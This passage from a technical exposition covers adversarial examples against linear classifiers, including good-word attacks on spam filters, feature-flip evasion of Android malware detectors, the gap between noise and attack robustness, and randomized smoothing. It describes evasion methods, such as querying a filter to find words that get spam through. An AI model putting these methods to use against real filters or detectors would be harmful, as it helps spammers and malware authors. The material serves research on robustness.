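We can find the smallest perturbation by listing the permitted flips that lower the margin, sorting them from largest effect to smallest, and adding up their effects in that order until the sum exceeds the margin. This always gives the minimum number of flips, because no other set of k flips can have a larger total effect than the first k on the list.

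Suppose the margin is 3 and the available flips lower it by 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The first two lower it by only 2.7, and adding the third brings the total to 3.6, so the attacker needs three flips. If the four effects are 1 each, three flips bring the margin only to zero, and under the strict convention the attacker needs all four. If the effects are 3.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, one flip is enough. The effects add up to 4 in all three cases, so the difference in the number of flips comes from how that total is spread among them.

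The method assumes that every flip adds the same amount to the perturbation's size. If flips differ in size, sorting them by effect per unit of size can fail to find the smallest perturbation. Suppose the margin is still 3, one flip has an effect of 2 and a size of 2, and another has an effect of 3.1 and a size of 4. The first has the better ratio but isn't enough alone, and making both flips gives a total size of 6. The second flip alone would be enough, with a size of 4. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which the best selection can depend on the combination of items as well as their individual ratios.

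*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* applies the sorting method to Android apps. Its attack goes through the features in order of absolute weight, removing any present feature that makes the app look malicious and adding any absent feature that makes it look harmless. Some features can't be removed, such as permissions in the app's manifest (the file that lists what the app needs), because deleting them would stop part of the app from working. Adding a feature is usually safer, since an attacker can insert code that the app never runs.

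### Attacks on spam filters

In one of the earliest measurements of this kind, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek counted how many harmless-looking words a spammer must add to get a message past a linear spam filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, which weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter. Each used almost 290,000 features, and they set both to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to labelling errors.

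They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message had a margin of 1. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through.

| What the attacker does | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses good words from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words and keeps the first good ones | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
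| Tests words and keeps the best ones | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail than the naive Bayes filter and missed 31% less spam. But it was much easier to fool for an attacker who could test words against it, because it relied more on a few large weights. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so one feature could supply 63% of the score change that the median message needed to get past the filter. An attacker who could only guess did slightly worse against the maximum entropy filter than against naive Bayes, presumably because they didn't know which words had the large weights. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to both filters.

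*Adversarial Learning* deals with an attacker who wants to disguise one message with as few changes as possible and sees only whether the filter blocks it. If features can take any value, this attacker can recover the relative weights by starting from a point close to the boundary and changing each feature on its own until the label flips. At a point where the example classifier has a score of 1, the label flips after a change of just over 0.5 in the first feature, 1 in the second or 0.5 in the third, so the weights have relative sizes 2 : 1 : 2.

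Yes/no features do not allow such fine adjustment. Lowd and Meek prove that determining whether a feature can affect the label is NP-complete, but the attacker doesn't need to know all the weights. Lowd and Meek's method starts from a legitimate message and treats every difference from the spam message as a change. It then undoes changes one by one, or replaces two with one, as long as the filter still lets the message through. They prove that the resulting message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

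They tested this 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, and calculated the true minimum from the sorted weights. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. Half of the disguises were within 14% of the minimum for naive Bayes and 17% for maximum entropy, and the worst were 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the first step (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy) because the method never found a word that made the difference between blocked and accepted. The method needed a median of 261,000 test messages for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy.

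Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. When words from the best list were added to spam, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less of it and the maximum entropy filter blocked more than 99% less. After retraining on disguised messages, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. However, the disguised messages in the second test used the same word lists as those in the retraining data, which weakens the evidence for retraining. A retrained filter is still linear, and a spammer could look for new words with large negative weights. Lowd and Meek say they assume and hope that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find such words.

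### Malware detectors and evenly spread weights

If a few large weights make a classifier easy to fool, spreading the weights more evenly should make it harder to fool. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* tests this on about 121,000 harmless and 5,600 malicious Android apps, using 10,000 yes/no features. It compares a standard linear classifier with one trained to keep every weight between a lower and an upper limit. The simulated attacker knows all the weights. Both classifiers are set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps.

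The standard classifier's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes to each malicious app, while the classifier with evenly spread weights took fifteen changes to fall as far. The paper describes this as an improvement of about ten times, although 15 divided by 2 is 7.5. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard classifier and 0.5 in the other, but weights, unlike the number of changes, depend on the classifier's scale. In exchange, the classifier with evenly spread weights had a slightly lower detection rate on unaltered apps than the best detector in the comparison.

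Fifteen changes may also be harder to make than they sound. The attack treats each flip as independent, but a real app has to keep working afterwards. Hiding a call to a system function, for example, may require new code that adds other suspicious features.

Demontis and colleagues measure evenness by dividing the sum of the absolute weights by the number of features times the largest absolute weight. It ranges from 1/d, when only one of the d weights is nonzero, to 1, when all have the same absolute value. The example classifier has an evenness of 5/(3 × 2) = 0.83. If the effects in the yes/no example are the absolute weights, the evenness is 0.32 when one flip is enough, 0.67 when it takes three and 1 when it takes four.

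They trained several linear classifiers on spam and on PDF files, using only 500 training examples each time and averaging the results over five repetitions. When attacks changed few features, the classifier trained to keep its largest weight small lost accuracy most slowly on both tasks.

On the PDF files, however, one classifier withstood the attack better than the standard one despite having less even weights. The features were counts of keywords, each representing an action in the file. Removing a keyword could break the file, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, up to the highest count in the training data. Only the negative weights matter against an attacker who can only raise values, but the evenness measure includes all the weights. In the running example, such an attacker has to raise the second feature by 4, since raising either of the others increases the score.

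## Telling dangerous directions from harmless ones

The smallest fooling perturbation is only one of infinitely many. At the example point x = (2, 1, 1), where the margin is 4, a perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) fools the classifier exactly when

−2δ₁ + δ₂ − 2δ₃ > 4.

At any correctly classified point of a linear classifier whose weights are not all zero, the perturbations that fool the classifier fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane. This plane is perpendicular to w and lies at distance ζ from the zero perturbation. Because angles are tied to straight-line length, ζ means the ℓ2 distance from here on unless another norm is given.

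This simple shape makes it easy to build new fooling perturbations from old ones. A fooling perturbation still fools when lengthened, because its push grows in proportion. Averaging two also works. For example, (−1, 1, −1) and (−3, 0, 0) have pushes of 5 and 6, and their average, (−2, 0.5, −0.5), has a push of 5.5. Adding a neutral vector leaves the push unchanged, so (−1, 1, −1) plus the neutral (3, 4, −1) gives (2, 5, −2), which still has a push of 5. This perturbation raises the first feature, whose weight is positive, so someone who checks the features one at a time could easily take it for harmless.

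### Angle and length

Let θ be the angle between a perturbation and −y w, the direction that leads straight to the decision boundary. A step of length t at this angle has a push of t‖w‖ cos θ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The push exceeds the margin when

t > ζ / cos θ.

If θ is below 90 degrees, the direction is a fooling direction, and a long enough step along it fools the classifier. At exactly 90 degrees, the direction is neutral. Above 90 degrees, every step raises the margin.

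| Angle from −y w | Length needed in the example | Multiple of ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.33 | 1 |
| 30° | 1.54 | 1.15 |
| 60° | 2.67 | 2 |
| 85° | 15.3 | 11.5 |
| 89° | 76.4 | 57.3 |
| 90° | no length is enough | – |

A rough estimate of w is nearly as useful to an attacker as the exact weights. A perturbation 30 degrees off the best direction has to be only 15% longer than the minimum, and one along (−1, 1, −1), which is about 16 degrees off, only 4% longer. Close to 90 degrees, however, a small change in angle greatly changes the required length.

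By this definition, half of all directions are fooling directions, since reversing a direction that raises the margin gives one that lowers it. When there are many features, most of these are of no practical use to an attacker, so calling a direction "fooling" means little without a limit on the size of the perturbation.

With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the useful directions are those with cos θ > ζ/ε. They form a cap on the sphere of all directions, centred on −y w. For ε = 2 in the example, the condition is cos θ > 2/3, so the cap extends 48 degrees from its centre and covers one sixth of the sphere. The cap is empty if the budget is ζ or less. As the budget grows, the cap widens towards half the sphere but never reaches it.

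The one-sixth figure depends on having only three features. Fawzi and colleagues quote a bound on the area of such caps. With 784 features, the bound puts a 48-degree cap's share of all directions below one part in 10¹⁰⁰. The extra features don't hinder an attacker who knows w, because the best direction is still at the centre of the cap.

The set of fooling perturbations has a different shape under other norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 allows a cube of perturbations with sides of length 2, and the ones that fool the classifier fill a pyramid at the corner (−1, 1, −1) that takes up 1/192 of the cube. A perturbation picked at random from the cube would fool the classifier about 0.5% of the time, even though the budget is 25% above the ℓ∞ distance of 0.8.

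### How many perpendicular directions can fool

The cap contains infinitely many directions, but most are slight variations on one another. A better measure of the variety of an attacker's options is the number of mutually perpendicular directions that each fool the classifier within the budget.

Suppose there are k of them. Each makes an angle with −y w whose cosine exceeds ζ/ε. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between one vector and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. So k(ζ/ε)² < 1, which gives

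k < (ε/ζ)².

With a budget of 2, the right-hand side is 2.25, so at most two mutually perpendicular directions can fool the classifier at the example point. One such pair is (−1.41, 1.41, 0) and (−0.47, −0.47, −1.89). Both have length 2, lie 45 degrees from −w and have a push of 4.24. The only line perpendicular to both runs along (2, 2, −1), which is neutral. Three mutually perpendicular fooling directions would need a budget above 2.31, which is √3 times the distance.

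Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that this limit is attainable. Their lemma gives the largest possible number of directions as (ε/ζ)² rounded down, or the number of features if that is smaller. The lemma includes directions that only just reach the boundary, so its count differs from the strict count when (ε/ζ)² is a whole number. For example, with a budget of exactly 2ζ and at least four features, the lemma allows four directions and the strict count allows three.

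They needed the count to estimate how many independent ways there are to fool a neural network. Near a given input, they treated the network's loss (the quantity that training makes small) as a linear function, with its gradient in place of w. They then constructed perpendicular perturbations that should each raise the loss by a chosen amount, and tested them on the real network. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44 successful perturbations per image and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. For a linear classifier to have 44, the input would have to be less than 0.75 from the decision boundary. For a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the average was 15.

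The paper prints the key ratio upside down in the formula that connects the lemma to the loss. The number of allowed directions grows with the square of the budget, but the formula as printed implies that a larger budget allows fewer. The construction is for ℓ2 only, and Tramèr and colleagues leave the equivalent for norms such as ℓ∞ as an open problem.

### One perturbation for a whole class

Nothing in the direction −y w depends on the input. The half-spaces at two points with the same true label therefore face the same way and differ only in how far their edges are from zero. An attacker can take advantage of this by adding one fixed perturbation to every input:

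f(x + δ) = w·x + (b + w·δ).

Adding δ to every input has the same effect as replacing the bias b with b + w·δ, which moves the decision boundary without turning it. For δ = (−1, 1, −1), the bias falls from −1 to −6 and the boundary moves 1.67 units into the positive side. The classifier now mislabels every point with true label +1 and an original score between 0 and 5, which means every such point on the positive side within 1.67 units of the old boundary.

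The same perturbation cannot fool the classifier at any correctly classified point with true label −1, because it lowers a score that is already negative. It may also correct some mistakes, for example by moving the score of a point with true label −1 from 3 to −2.

An attacker with a budget of ε can prepare a single perturbation in advance to use against one class. If it has size ε and points in the best direction for the chosen norm, it fools the classifier at every correctly classified point of that class with ζ < ε. Tailoring the perturbation to each input could make some of the changes smaller, but it could not fool the classifier at any additional points unless the feature values are limited. With such limits, tailoring may help because a feature already at its limit in one input may have room to move in another.

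A single perturbation is much less effective against both classes at once. If the classes are of equal size and the classifier starts with no errors, a shared perturbation cannot bring accuracy below 50%. To lower it further, the attacker needs a second perturbation with the signs reversed and has to know which class each input belongs to. This limit doesn't affect a spammer, who needs to disguise only one class. Lowd and Meek's lists of good words are bias shifts of this kind, as long as the messages do not already contain the words.

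A universal adversarial perturbation is a single perturbation that works on many inputs. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) study how many inputs an attacker can move across the boundary when only certain directions are available. For a linear classifier, they use one perturbation for all the inputs in their proof, and it fools as many inputs as perturbations chosen separately for each would. When the boundary is curved, the best direction can change from point to point, so a shared perturbation may fail to move some points across the boundary that a tailored one would.

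### Why random noise rarely fools the classifier

Random noise lacks the one thing a universal perturbation gets right, its direction. Suppose the noise n adds an independent Gaussian (bell-curve) error with standard deviation σ to each feature. The change in score, w·n, is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian errors, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The noise fools the classifier when it moves the score the wrong way by more than the margin, which is ζ‖w‖. The length of w cancels, and the probability is

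Φ(−ζ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

At the example point, noise with σ = 0.5 fools the classifier 0.4% of the time, and noise with σ = 1 fools it 9% of the time. The probability stays below 50% for any σ, because the noise n and its reverse −n are equally likely and cannot both fool the classifier.

The number of features d does not appear in the formula. Noise is weaker in high dimensions only relative to its length, which is about σ√d. With 784 features and σ equal to ζ, the noise vector is about 28 times as long as the distance to the boundary, yet it fools the classifier only 16% of the time because nearly all of its length lies in neutral directions.

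The squared cosines between a random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. By symmetry, each squared cosine averages 1/d, so the typical cosine with w has size 1/√d. For d = 784, this is 0.036, or an angle of about 88 degrees. Half of the time, the step goes away from the boundary instead of towards it.

A random perturbation of fixed length must be about √d/1.645 times as long as ζ to fool the classifier 5% of the time when d is large, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. With three features, the exact ratio is 1.11.

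| Number of features | Typical cosine with w | Length that fools 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (running example) | 0.58 | 1.11 ζ |
| 784 (28 × 28 grey image) | 0.036 | 17 ζ |
| 3,072 (32 × 32 colour image) | 0.018 | 34 ζ |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 colour image) | 0.0026 | 236 ζ |

In three dimensions, a random perturbation is almost as dangerous as one of the same size chosen by an attacker, but it is far less dangerous when the input has as many features as an ordinary photograph.

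### The √d theorem

Fawzi and colleagues turned this into a theorem about averages over a whole data set. They measure resistance to attack by the average distance to the boundary, ρ_adv. To measure resistance to noise, they choose an error level p and find, for each input, the greatest length at which a random perturbation flips the predicted label with probability at most p. The average of these lengths is ρ_noise. For a linear classifier and any p below 1/12, they prove that

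max(C₁√d, 1) ρ_adv ≤ ρ_noise ≤ C₂√d ρ_adv,

where C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/p)) and C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12p). Neither constant depends on the data, the weights or the number of features. For p = 1%, C₁ is 0.31 and C₂ is 1.07.

The proof bounds the share of the sphere covered by a cap of directions. At a point with distance ζ, a random perturbation of length t flips the label if its direction falls in the cap where cos θ is at least ζ/t. This cap covers at most 2 exp(−dζ²/2t²) of the sphere. Setting that expression equal to p and solving for t gives the lower bound, because noise of the resulting length, C₁√d ζ, flips the label no more than a fraction p of the time. The upper bound follows in the same way from a minimum for the cap's share, (1/12)(1 − ζ²/t²)^d. The bounds on t/ζ are the same at every point, so averaging over the data is easy.

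A sharper upper bound is 1/√(1 − (12p)^(1/d)). With this bound, the theorem places the ratio between 8.6 and 19.2 for 784 features and p = 1%. The normal approximation gives √784/2.33, or 12.0.

The gap was checked on two pairs of image classes with a linear support vector machine, a standard method for training linear classifiers. All images were scaled to length 1, and p was 1%.

| Task | Features | Average distance | Average noise length | Measured ratio | √d/2.33 |
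|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 4 and 5 | 784 | 0.08 | 0.97 | about 12 | 12.0 |
| Aeroplanes and cars | 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.94 | about 24 | 23.8 |

The agreement is very good, perhaps a little better than the data can support. An average distance that rounds to 0.04 could be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.045, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 21 to 27. Both averages also include misclassified points, and the classifier for aeroplanes and cars misclassified about 21% of the test images.

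To flip even 1% of the predictions, the noise had to be almost as long as the image, while a well-aimed change of 4% to 8% of the image's length was enough on average. The average distance halved between the two tasks, but the noise length hardly changed because the larger number of features made up for the difference. A tester who tested only with noise would therefore have judged the two classifiers about equally robust.

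### Estimating the distance from noise

The noise formula also works in reverse. If noise with standard deviation σ fools a linear classifier with probability p at some point, the distance at that point is

ζ = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This makes it possible to estimate ζ without knowing the weights or even seeing the score. It is enough to submit noisy copies of the input and count the wrong labels.

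Suppose a tester submits 1,000 copies of the example point with σ = 1 and 91 get the wrong label. The estimate of ζ is 1.33, with a margin of error of about 0.11 at 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the classifier would mislabel about one copy in 20 million, so the tester would almost certainly see no errors. Because the classifier is linear, that result would still give a lower bound on ζ. The error rate would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which means ζ is at least 0.69. Submitting a million copies without an error would only raise this bound to 1.13, so increasing the noise is a much more efficient way to improve the estimate.

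Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use the same formula to protect classifiers that are not linear. Randomised smoothing wraps an existing classifier in a new one, which outputs whichever class the original picks most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. With two classes, if the original picks the leading class with probability p_A, above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

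σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can change the new classifier's output. This length is the certified radius.

Smoothing does not change a linear classifier's predictions. At any correctly classified point, noise fools the classifier less than half of the time, so the most frequent label under noise is the one it already gave. At such a point, p_A is Φ(ζ/σ) and the certified radius is exactly ζ. No larger radius could be certified, because some perturbation just longer than ζ fools the classifier.

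The formula holds for other classifiers because a linear one is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues consider all classifiers that pick the leading class with probability p_A under noise around x. They show that, for any fixed perturbation δ, the one that picks this class least often under noise around x + δ is linear, with its boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of picking the class there is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when δ is shorter than the certified radius.

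The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original. A neural network may label nearly all noisy copies of an image correctly and still be fooled by a very small perturbation, because the misclassified region is so thin that noise almost never lands in it. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier work that used resistance to noise as a stand-in for resistance to attack. This is sound for a linear classifier once the formula has converted noise resistance into attack resistance, but it is a guess for a neural network.

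The results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also show that certifying even a small radius takes much larger noise. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images. For an image with about 150,000 values, that noise has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times the radius.

### Attackers confined to a random subspace

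In a case between a fully informed attacker and pure noise, k directions are chosen at random and the attacker then finds the best combination of them. The combinations form a k-dimensional subspace. To reach the boundary, the attacker must move the input a distance equal to the margin divided by the length of w's projection onto that subspace, as with changes that have a fixed total.

On average, a random subspace of k dimensions contains a fraction k/d of the squared length of w. The projection therefore has a length of about ‖w‖√(k/d), and the shortest fooling perturbation has a length of about

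ζ √(d/k).

When k = d, this is the ordinary distance. When k is 1% of d, it is ten times the distance. For a photograph with 150,000 values, noise must be 236 times the distance to succeed on one try in twenty, so an attacker who controls only 1% of the dimensions can still do far better than noise.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this with explicit constants for linear classifiers with any number of classes. The constants depend on k and the confidence level, but not on d. With two classes and k = 250, the length is between 0.87 and 1.19 times ζ√(d/k) with probability above 97%. For k = 1, the range is unavoidably wide because the cosine between w and a single random line varies a lot. That case also differs from a single draw of noise, because the attacker can move in either direction along the line and as far as necessary.

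Combining this result with the bias shift, Dohmatob and colleagues show that a single perturbation from a random subspace can fool the classifier at every point of a class that is close enough to the boundary. For any t between 0 and √(k/d), with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−t²d/2), the perturbation works for all points of the class whose distance from the boundary is below ε(√(k/d) − t). For d = 150,000, k = 1,500 and t = 0.02, it works for all those within 0.08ε of the boundary, with at most about a 2 in 10 trillion chance of failure.

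Part of the motivation was an attack on ImageNet networks that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000 and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. For a linear classifier, the formula would make the smallest fooling perturbation under that restriction about 9.5 times the distance to the decision boundary. But choosing features at random is not quite the same as choosing a random subspace. If a classifier relies on a single feature, a random 1% of the features will exclude it 99% of the time, and changes to the other features are all neutral. A random subspace mixes all the features, so w almost always has a nonzero component in it.

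### What a clean noise test can miss

Adding noise with σ = 0.25 to each feature of a 784-feature image produces a change with a length of about 7. If a linear classifier labels 1,000 noisy copies correctly, the test supports only the earlier bound of 0.69, because the relevant quantity is the noise per feature. Comparing the noise's total length with an attacker's ℓ2 budget overstates the classifier's safety about tenfold.

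The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent from feature to feature, but real disturbances are often correlated. A change in lighting alters every pixel in the same direction, and a badly calibrated sensor may add the same error to all its readings. Such errors do not cancel out, and if they line up with w, they can be as effective as an attack.

An artificial example from Fawzi and colleagues shows how bad this can get, although they use it to compare independent noise with attacks. Each image contains one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier that compares the sum of all the pixels with a threshold gets every image right, and every image is 0.1 from its boundary. At 2,500 pixels, random perturbations have to be at least 15 times as long as that distance to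 flip 1% of the labels.

All the weights in this classifier are equal, so a uniform change in brightness is parallel to the weight vector w. If the line is 1 unit brighter than the background, darkening every pixel by just over 0.002 makes the classifier mislabel every image with a vertical line.

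## Judging whether a fooling perturbation changes the true class

Darkening an image slightly leaves a vertical line vertical, so a classifier that changes its label in response has made a mistake. Many fooling perturbations are harder to judge. The criterion holds the true label y fixed, but a step against the weights may turn the input into a real member of the other class. The new label is then correct, and the perturbation counts as fooling only because the criterion still uses the old one.

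The weights and bias cannot show whether a fooling perturbation changed the true class, because they determine only the model's predictions. Sometimes the kind of change is enough to tell. A spam message is still spam after the spammer adds harmless words to it, and an app that still runs its malicious code is still malware. In other cases, we need a second rule that gives the true class of any input.

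### A true rule for the running example

Suppose the true class is the sign of the true score x₁ + x₃ − 1.5. The true weight vector is then v = (1, 0, 1), so the second feature doesn't affect the true class, although the model gives it a weight of −1. The example point x = (2, 1, 1) has a true score of 1.5, so its label of +1 is correct.

The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the model's boundary is (−0.89, 0.44, −0.89), with length 1.33. It lowers the true score by 1.78, to −0.28, so the altered point's true class is −1. The smallest ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations also change the true class.

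An attacker who wants to keep the true class can lower the first and third features by at most 1.5 in total. Lowering them by the full 1.5 supplies a push of 3, and raising the second feature by 1 supplies the rest. The shortest such perturbation is (−0.75, 1, −0.75), with length 1.46. It ends on both the classifier's boundary and the true class boundary, so the attacker has to lower the first and third features slightly less and raise the second slightly more, as in (−0.74, 1.05, −0.74).

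A stricter attacker keeps the true score unchanged. Any change to the first feature must then cancel against a change to the third, and because the model weights these two features equally, the changes also cancel in the model's score. The attacker can therefore move the model's score only through the second feature, which has to rise by 4.

| Norm | Shortest to the model's boundary | Shortest that keeps the true class | Shortest that keeps the true score |
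|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 4 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |

Keeping the class costs this attacker only 9% more length in ℓ2, but keeping the score triples the length.

Holding the label fixed can also hide a mistake. The true boundary is 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06 from the example point, closer than the model's boundary. A step that crosses the true boundary but not the model's changes the true class, while the model still predicts +1.

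| Perturbation δ | Model score | True score | Fools, with y fixed? | Is the model wrong about x + δ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.9, 0.45, −0.9) | −0.05 | −0.3 | yes | no |
| (−0.74, 1.05, −0.74) | −0.01 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| (0, 4.1, 0) | −0.1 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| (−0.8, 0, −0.8) | 0.8 | −0.1 | no | yes |

A larger distance ζ is therefore not always better. Any model that gives the label +1 to every point within 1.33 of this one, as the example model does, mislabels some of them. For this point, the fixed-label test is reliable only for budgets up to 1.06, because no perturbation within that limit can change the true class.

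### Consistent attacks

Petersen and Zech require an adversarial example to keep its true class. Vilucchio and colleagues use the stricter condition, defining a consistent attack as a perturbation within the budget that changes the model's predicted label but not the true score. The model's original label may be wrong, so a consistent attack does not always "fool" the model. If the true rule gives only a probability for each class, keeping the true score unchanged also preserves those probabilities, which they regard as the natural equivalent of keeping the label.

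For a linear true rule, the true score stays the same exactly when v·δ = 0. A consistent attack on the input x exists if and only if

ε × min over ν of ‖w − νv‖* ≥ |f(x)|,

where ν can be any number and ‖·‖* is again the dual norm. The minimum measures how far w is from the nearest multiple of the true weights. Vilucchio and colleagues state this for classifiers without a bias, but the condition also holds with one, since only changes in the scores matter.

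The proof builds on Hölder's inequality. Because v·δ = 0, subtracting any multiple of v from w makes no difference to the change in the model's score:

w·δ = (w − νv)·δ.

The change is therefore at most ε‖w − νv‖* for every ν. A standard duality result in convex analysis shows that some permitted perturbation attains the smallest of these bounds. If δ leaves the true score unchanged, so does −δ, so the attacker can use whichever one pushes towards the boundary.

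If w is a multiple of v, the minimum is zero and no budget is large enough for a consistent attack at a point off the boundary. The model can still have a small ζ, but every perturbation that moves a point across its boundary also changes the true score.

In ℓ2, the nearest multiple of v is the projection of w onto it. For the running example this is 2v, which leaves

w⊥ = (2, −1, 2) − 2(1, 0, 1) = (0, −1, 0).

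This unshared part has length 1, so the shortest consistent attack has length 4/1 = 4, as before.

For other norms, the projection can overstate what the attacker can do. The earlier example in which the three features have a fixed total is the same problem with v = (1, 1, 1). The projection leaves (1, −2, 1), whose ℓ1 norm is 4. Subtracting the best multiple of v, ν = 2, leaves (0, −3, 0), whose ℓ1 norm is 3. Dividing the margin of 4 by 3 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1.33, which matches the direct calculation.

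### How many points have a consistent attack

If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the model has no bias, the score is Gaussian too. The share of inputs with a consistent ℓ2 attack is then

2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖ / s) − 1,

where s is the standard deviation of the model's score. Suppose the three features are independent with standard deviation 1, and the example weights have their bias set to zero. Then s = 3. With a budget of 1, the share is 2Φ(1/3) − 1, or about 26%. For unrestricted perturbations, ‖w‖ replaces ‖w⊥‖ and the share is 2Φ(1) − 1, or about 68%.

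An attacker can flip the prediction and keep the true class at between 26% and 68% of points. The lower limit counts only consistent attacks, which always keep the true class, and the upper limit counts all perturbations. In the running example, the class-preserving attack was much closer in length to the unrestricted attack than to the consistent one.

The two kinds of attacker differ only in how far their budgets go. Let ρ be the distance from w to the nearest multiple of v, divided by ‖w‖*. An attacker restricted to consistent attacks with budget ε can fool the model at the same points as an unrestricted attacker with budget ρε. For the example weights, ρ is 1/3 in ℓ2, 1/5 in ℓ∞ and 1/2 in ℓ1. Under the same Gaussian assumption, and with a true rule that has no bias and no label noise, Vilucchio and colleagues also prove that the robust error under consistent attacks is at least ρ times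 the ordinary robust error. (The robust error is the share of points that the model already misclassifies or that an attacker can make it misclassify within the budget.)

### More data and more parameters

More training data should help against consistent attacks, because it brings the model's weights closer to the true ones. Vilucchio and colleagues calculate how much it helps as the number of training examples n and the number of features d both grow without limit in a fixed ratio. They assume independent Gaussian features of equal variance and a linear true rule. Simulations with 500 features agreed well with the calculation.

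With very little data, the robust error is the same for consistent and unrestricted attacks because the learned weights w are almost unrelated to the true ones. In high dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so w⊥, the part of w perpendicular to the true weights, is almost all of w. As n/d grows, both errors fall, but the error under consistent attacks falls faster because extra data shrinks w⊥, the only part of w those attacks can use, while unrestricted attacks can still use all of w.

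If the true weights can take any value, even the best possible estimator leaves some of the unshared part at any finite ratio of examples to features. If the true weights are sparse or come from a discrete set, exact recovery can become possible with enough data. Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that consistent attacks are irreducible under their assumptions. Those assumptions matter because real problems may well have sparse rules.

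The second model is overparameterised, meaning that the learner uses more weights than the true rule needs. The true rule acts on d hidden features, while the learner sees p noisy measurements derived from them. The attacker changes the hidden features. The learner trains against attacks, with the settings tuned for the lowest error.

Over the plotted range of p/n, a larger p reduced the total error under consistent attacks but slightly increased the share of points that the model classifies correctly without an attack and incorrectly under one. The total error still fell because it also includes the model's mistakes on unattacked points, which fell by more. A two-layer neural network trained on the same kind of data showed the same pattern.

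Both trends reverse in the limit of extreme overparameterisation. Subtracting one of the paper's formulas from the other shows that ordinary mistakes are increasing there, which leaves fewer correctly classified points to attack. Even in a linear model, then, whether more parameters make a classifier more vulnerable depends on which error one counts and how large p/n already is.

Tests on images of digits and shoes gave similar results. But the researchers labeled the images with a linear classifier they had trained beforehand, so that they would know the true rule. The tests therefore cannot show whether a person would still see the same digit or shoe after the attack.

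### Strong adversarial examples

A perturbation can move the true score a little without changing what a person would call the input. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, allow for this by setting two limits. A strong adversarial example changes the predicted label, has a total ℓ2 size of at most ε, and moves the input by at most c along the signal direction, the direction that distinguishes the true classes. (They write the second limit as δ.)

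In their model, each class is a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the signal direction runs from one class's centre to the other's. The best classifier has its weights along that line. Let θ be the angle between w and the signal direction. The attacker's largest push, divided by the length of w, is

β cos θ + √(ε² − β²) sin θ, where β = min(ε cos θ, c).

The attacker moves as far along the signal direction as the limit allows and uses the rest of the budget at right angles to it. At a correctly classified point, the attack succeeds when this quantity exceeds ζ.

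The same formula covers all three attackers in the running example, where the signal direction is that of v and θ is 19.5 degrees.

| Limit c on movement along the signal | Shortest perturbation to the model's boundary |
|---|---|
| 0 (true score unchanged) | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 |
| 1.06 (as far as the true boundary) | 1.46 |
| 1.26 or more (no effective limit) | 1.33 |

Shi and Ding use one limit for all points. This limit does not guarantee that a point keeps its true class, because a point very close to the true boundary can cross it with a small movement.

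Their main result is about how far apart the classes must be. Let μ be half the distance between the centres. If μ is 3σ, the best classifier misclassifies only about 0.1% of points. But random noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, and Shi and Ding argue that a perturbation somewhat shorter than this is hard to notice. For a classifier to resist every such perturbation, μ must grow in proportion to √d. This growth isn't necessary if the classifier only has to resist strong adversarial examples and its weights line up closely enough with the signal.

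One of their settings has 361 features, σ = 1, μ = 4, ε = 5.7 and c = 1.2. For a classifier whose boundary passes midway between the centres, their theorems give the following error rates.

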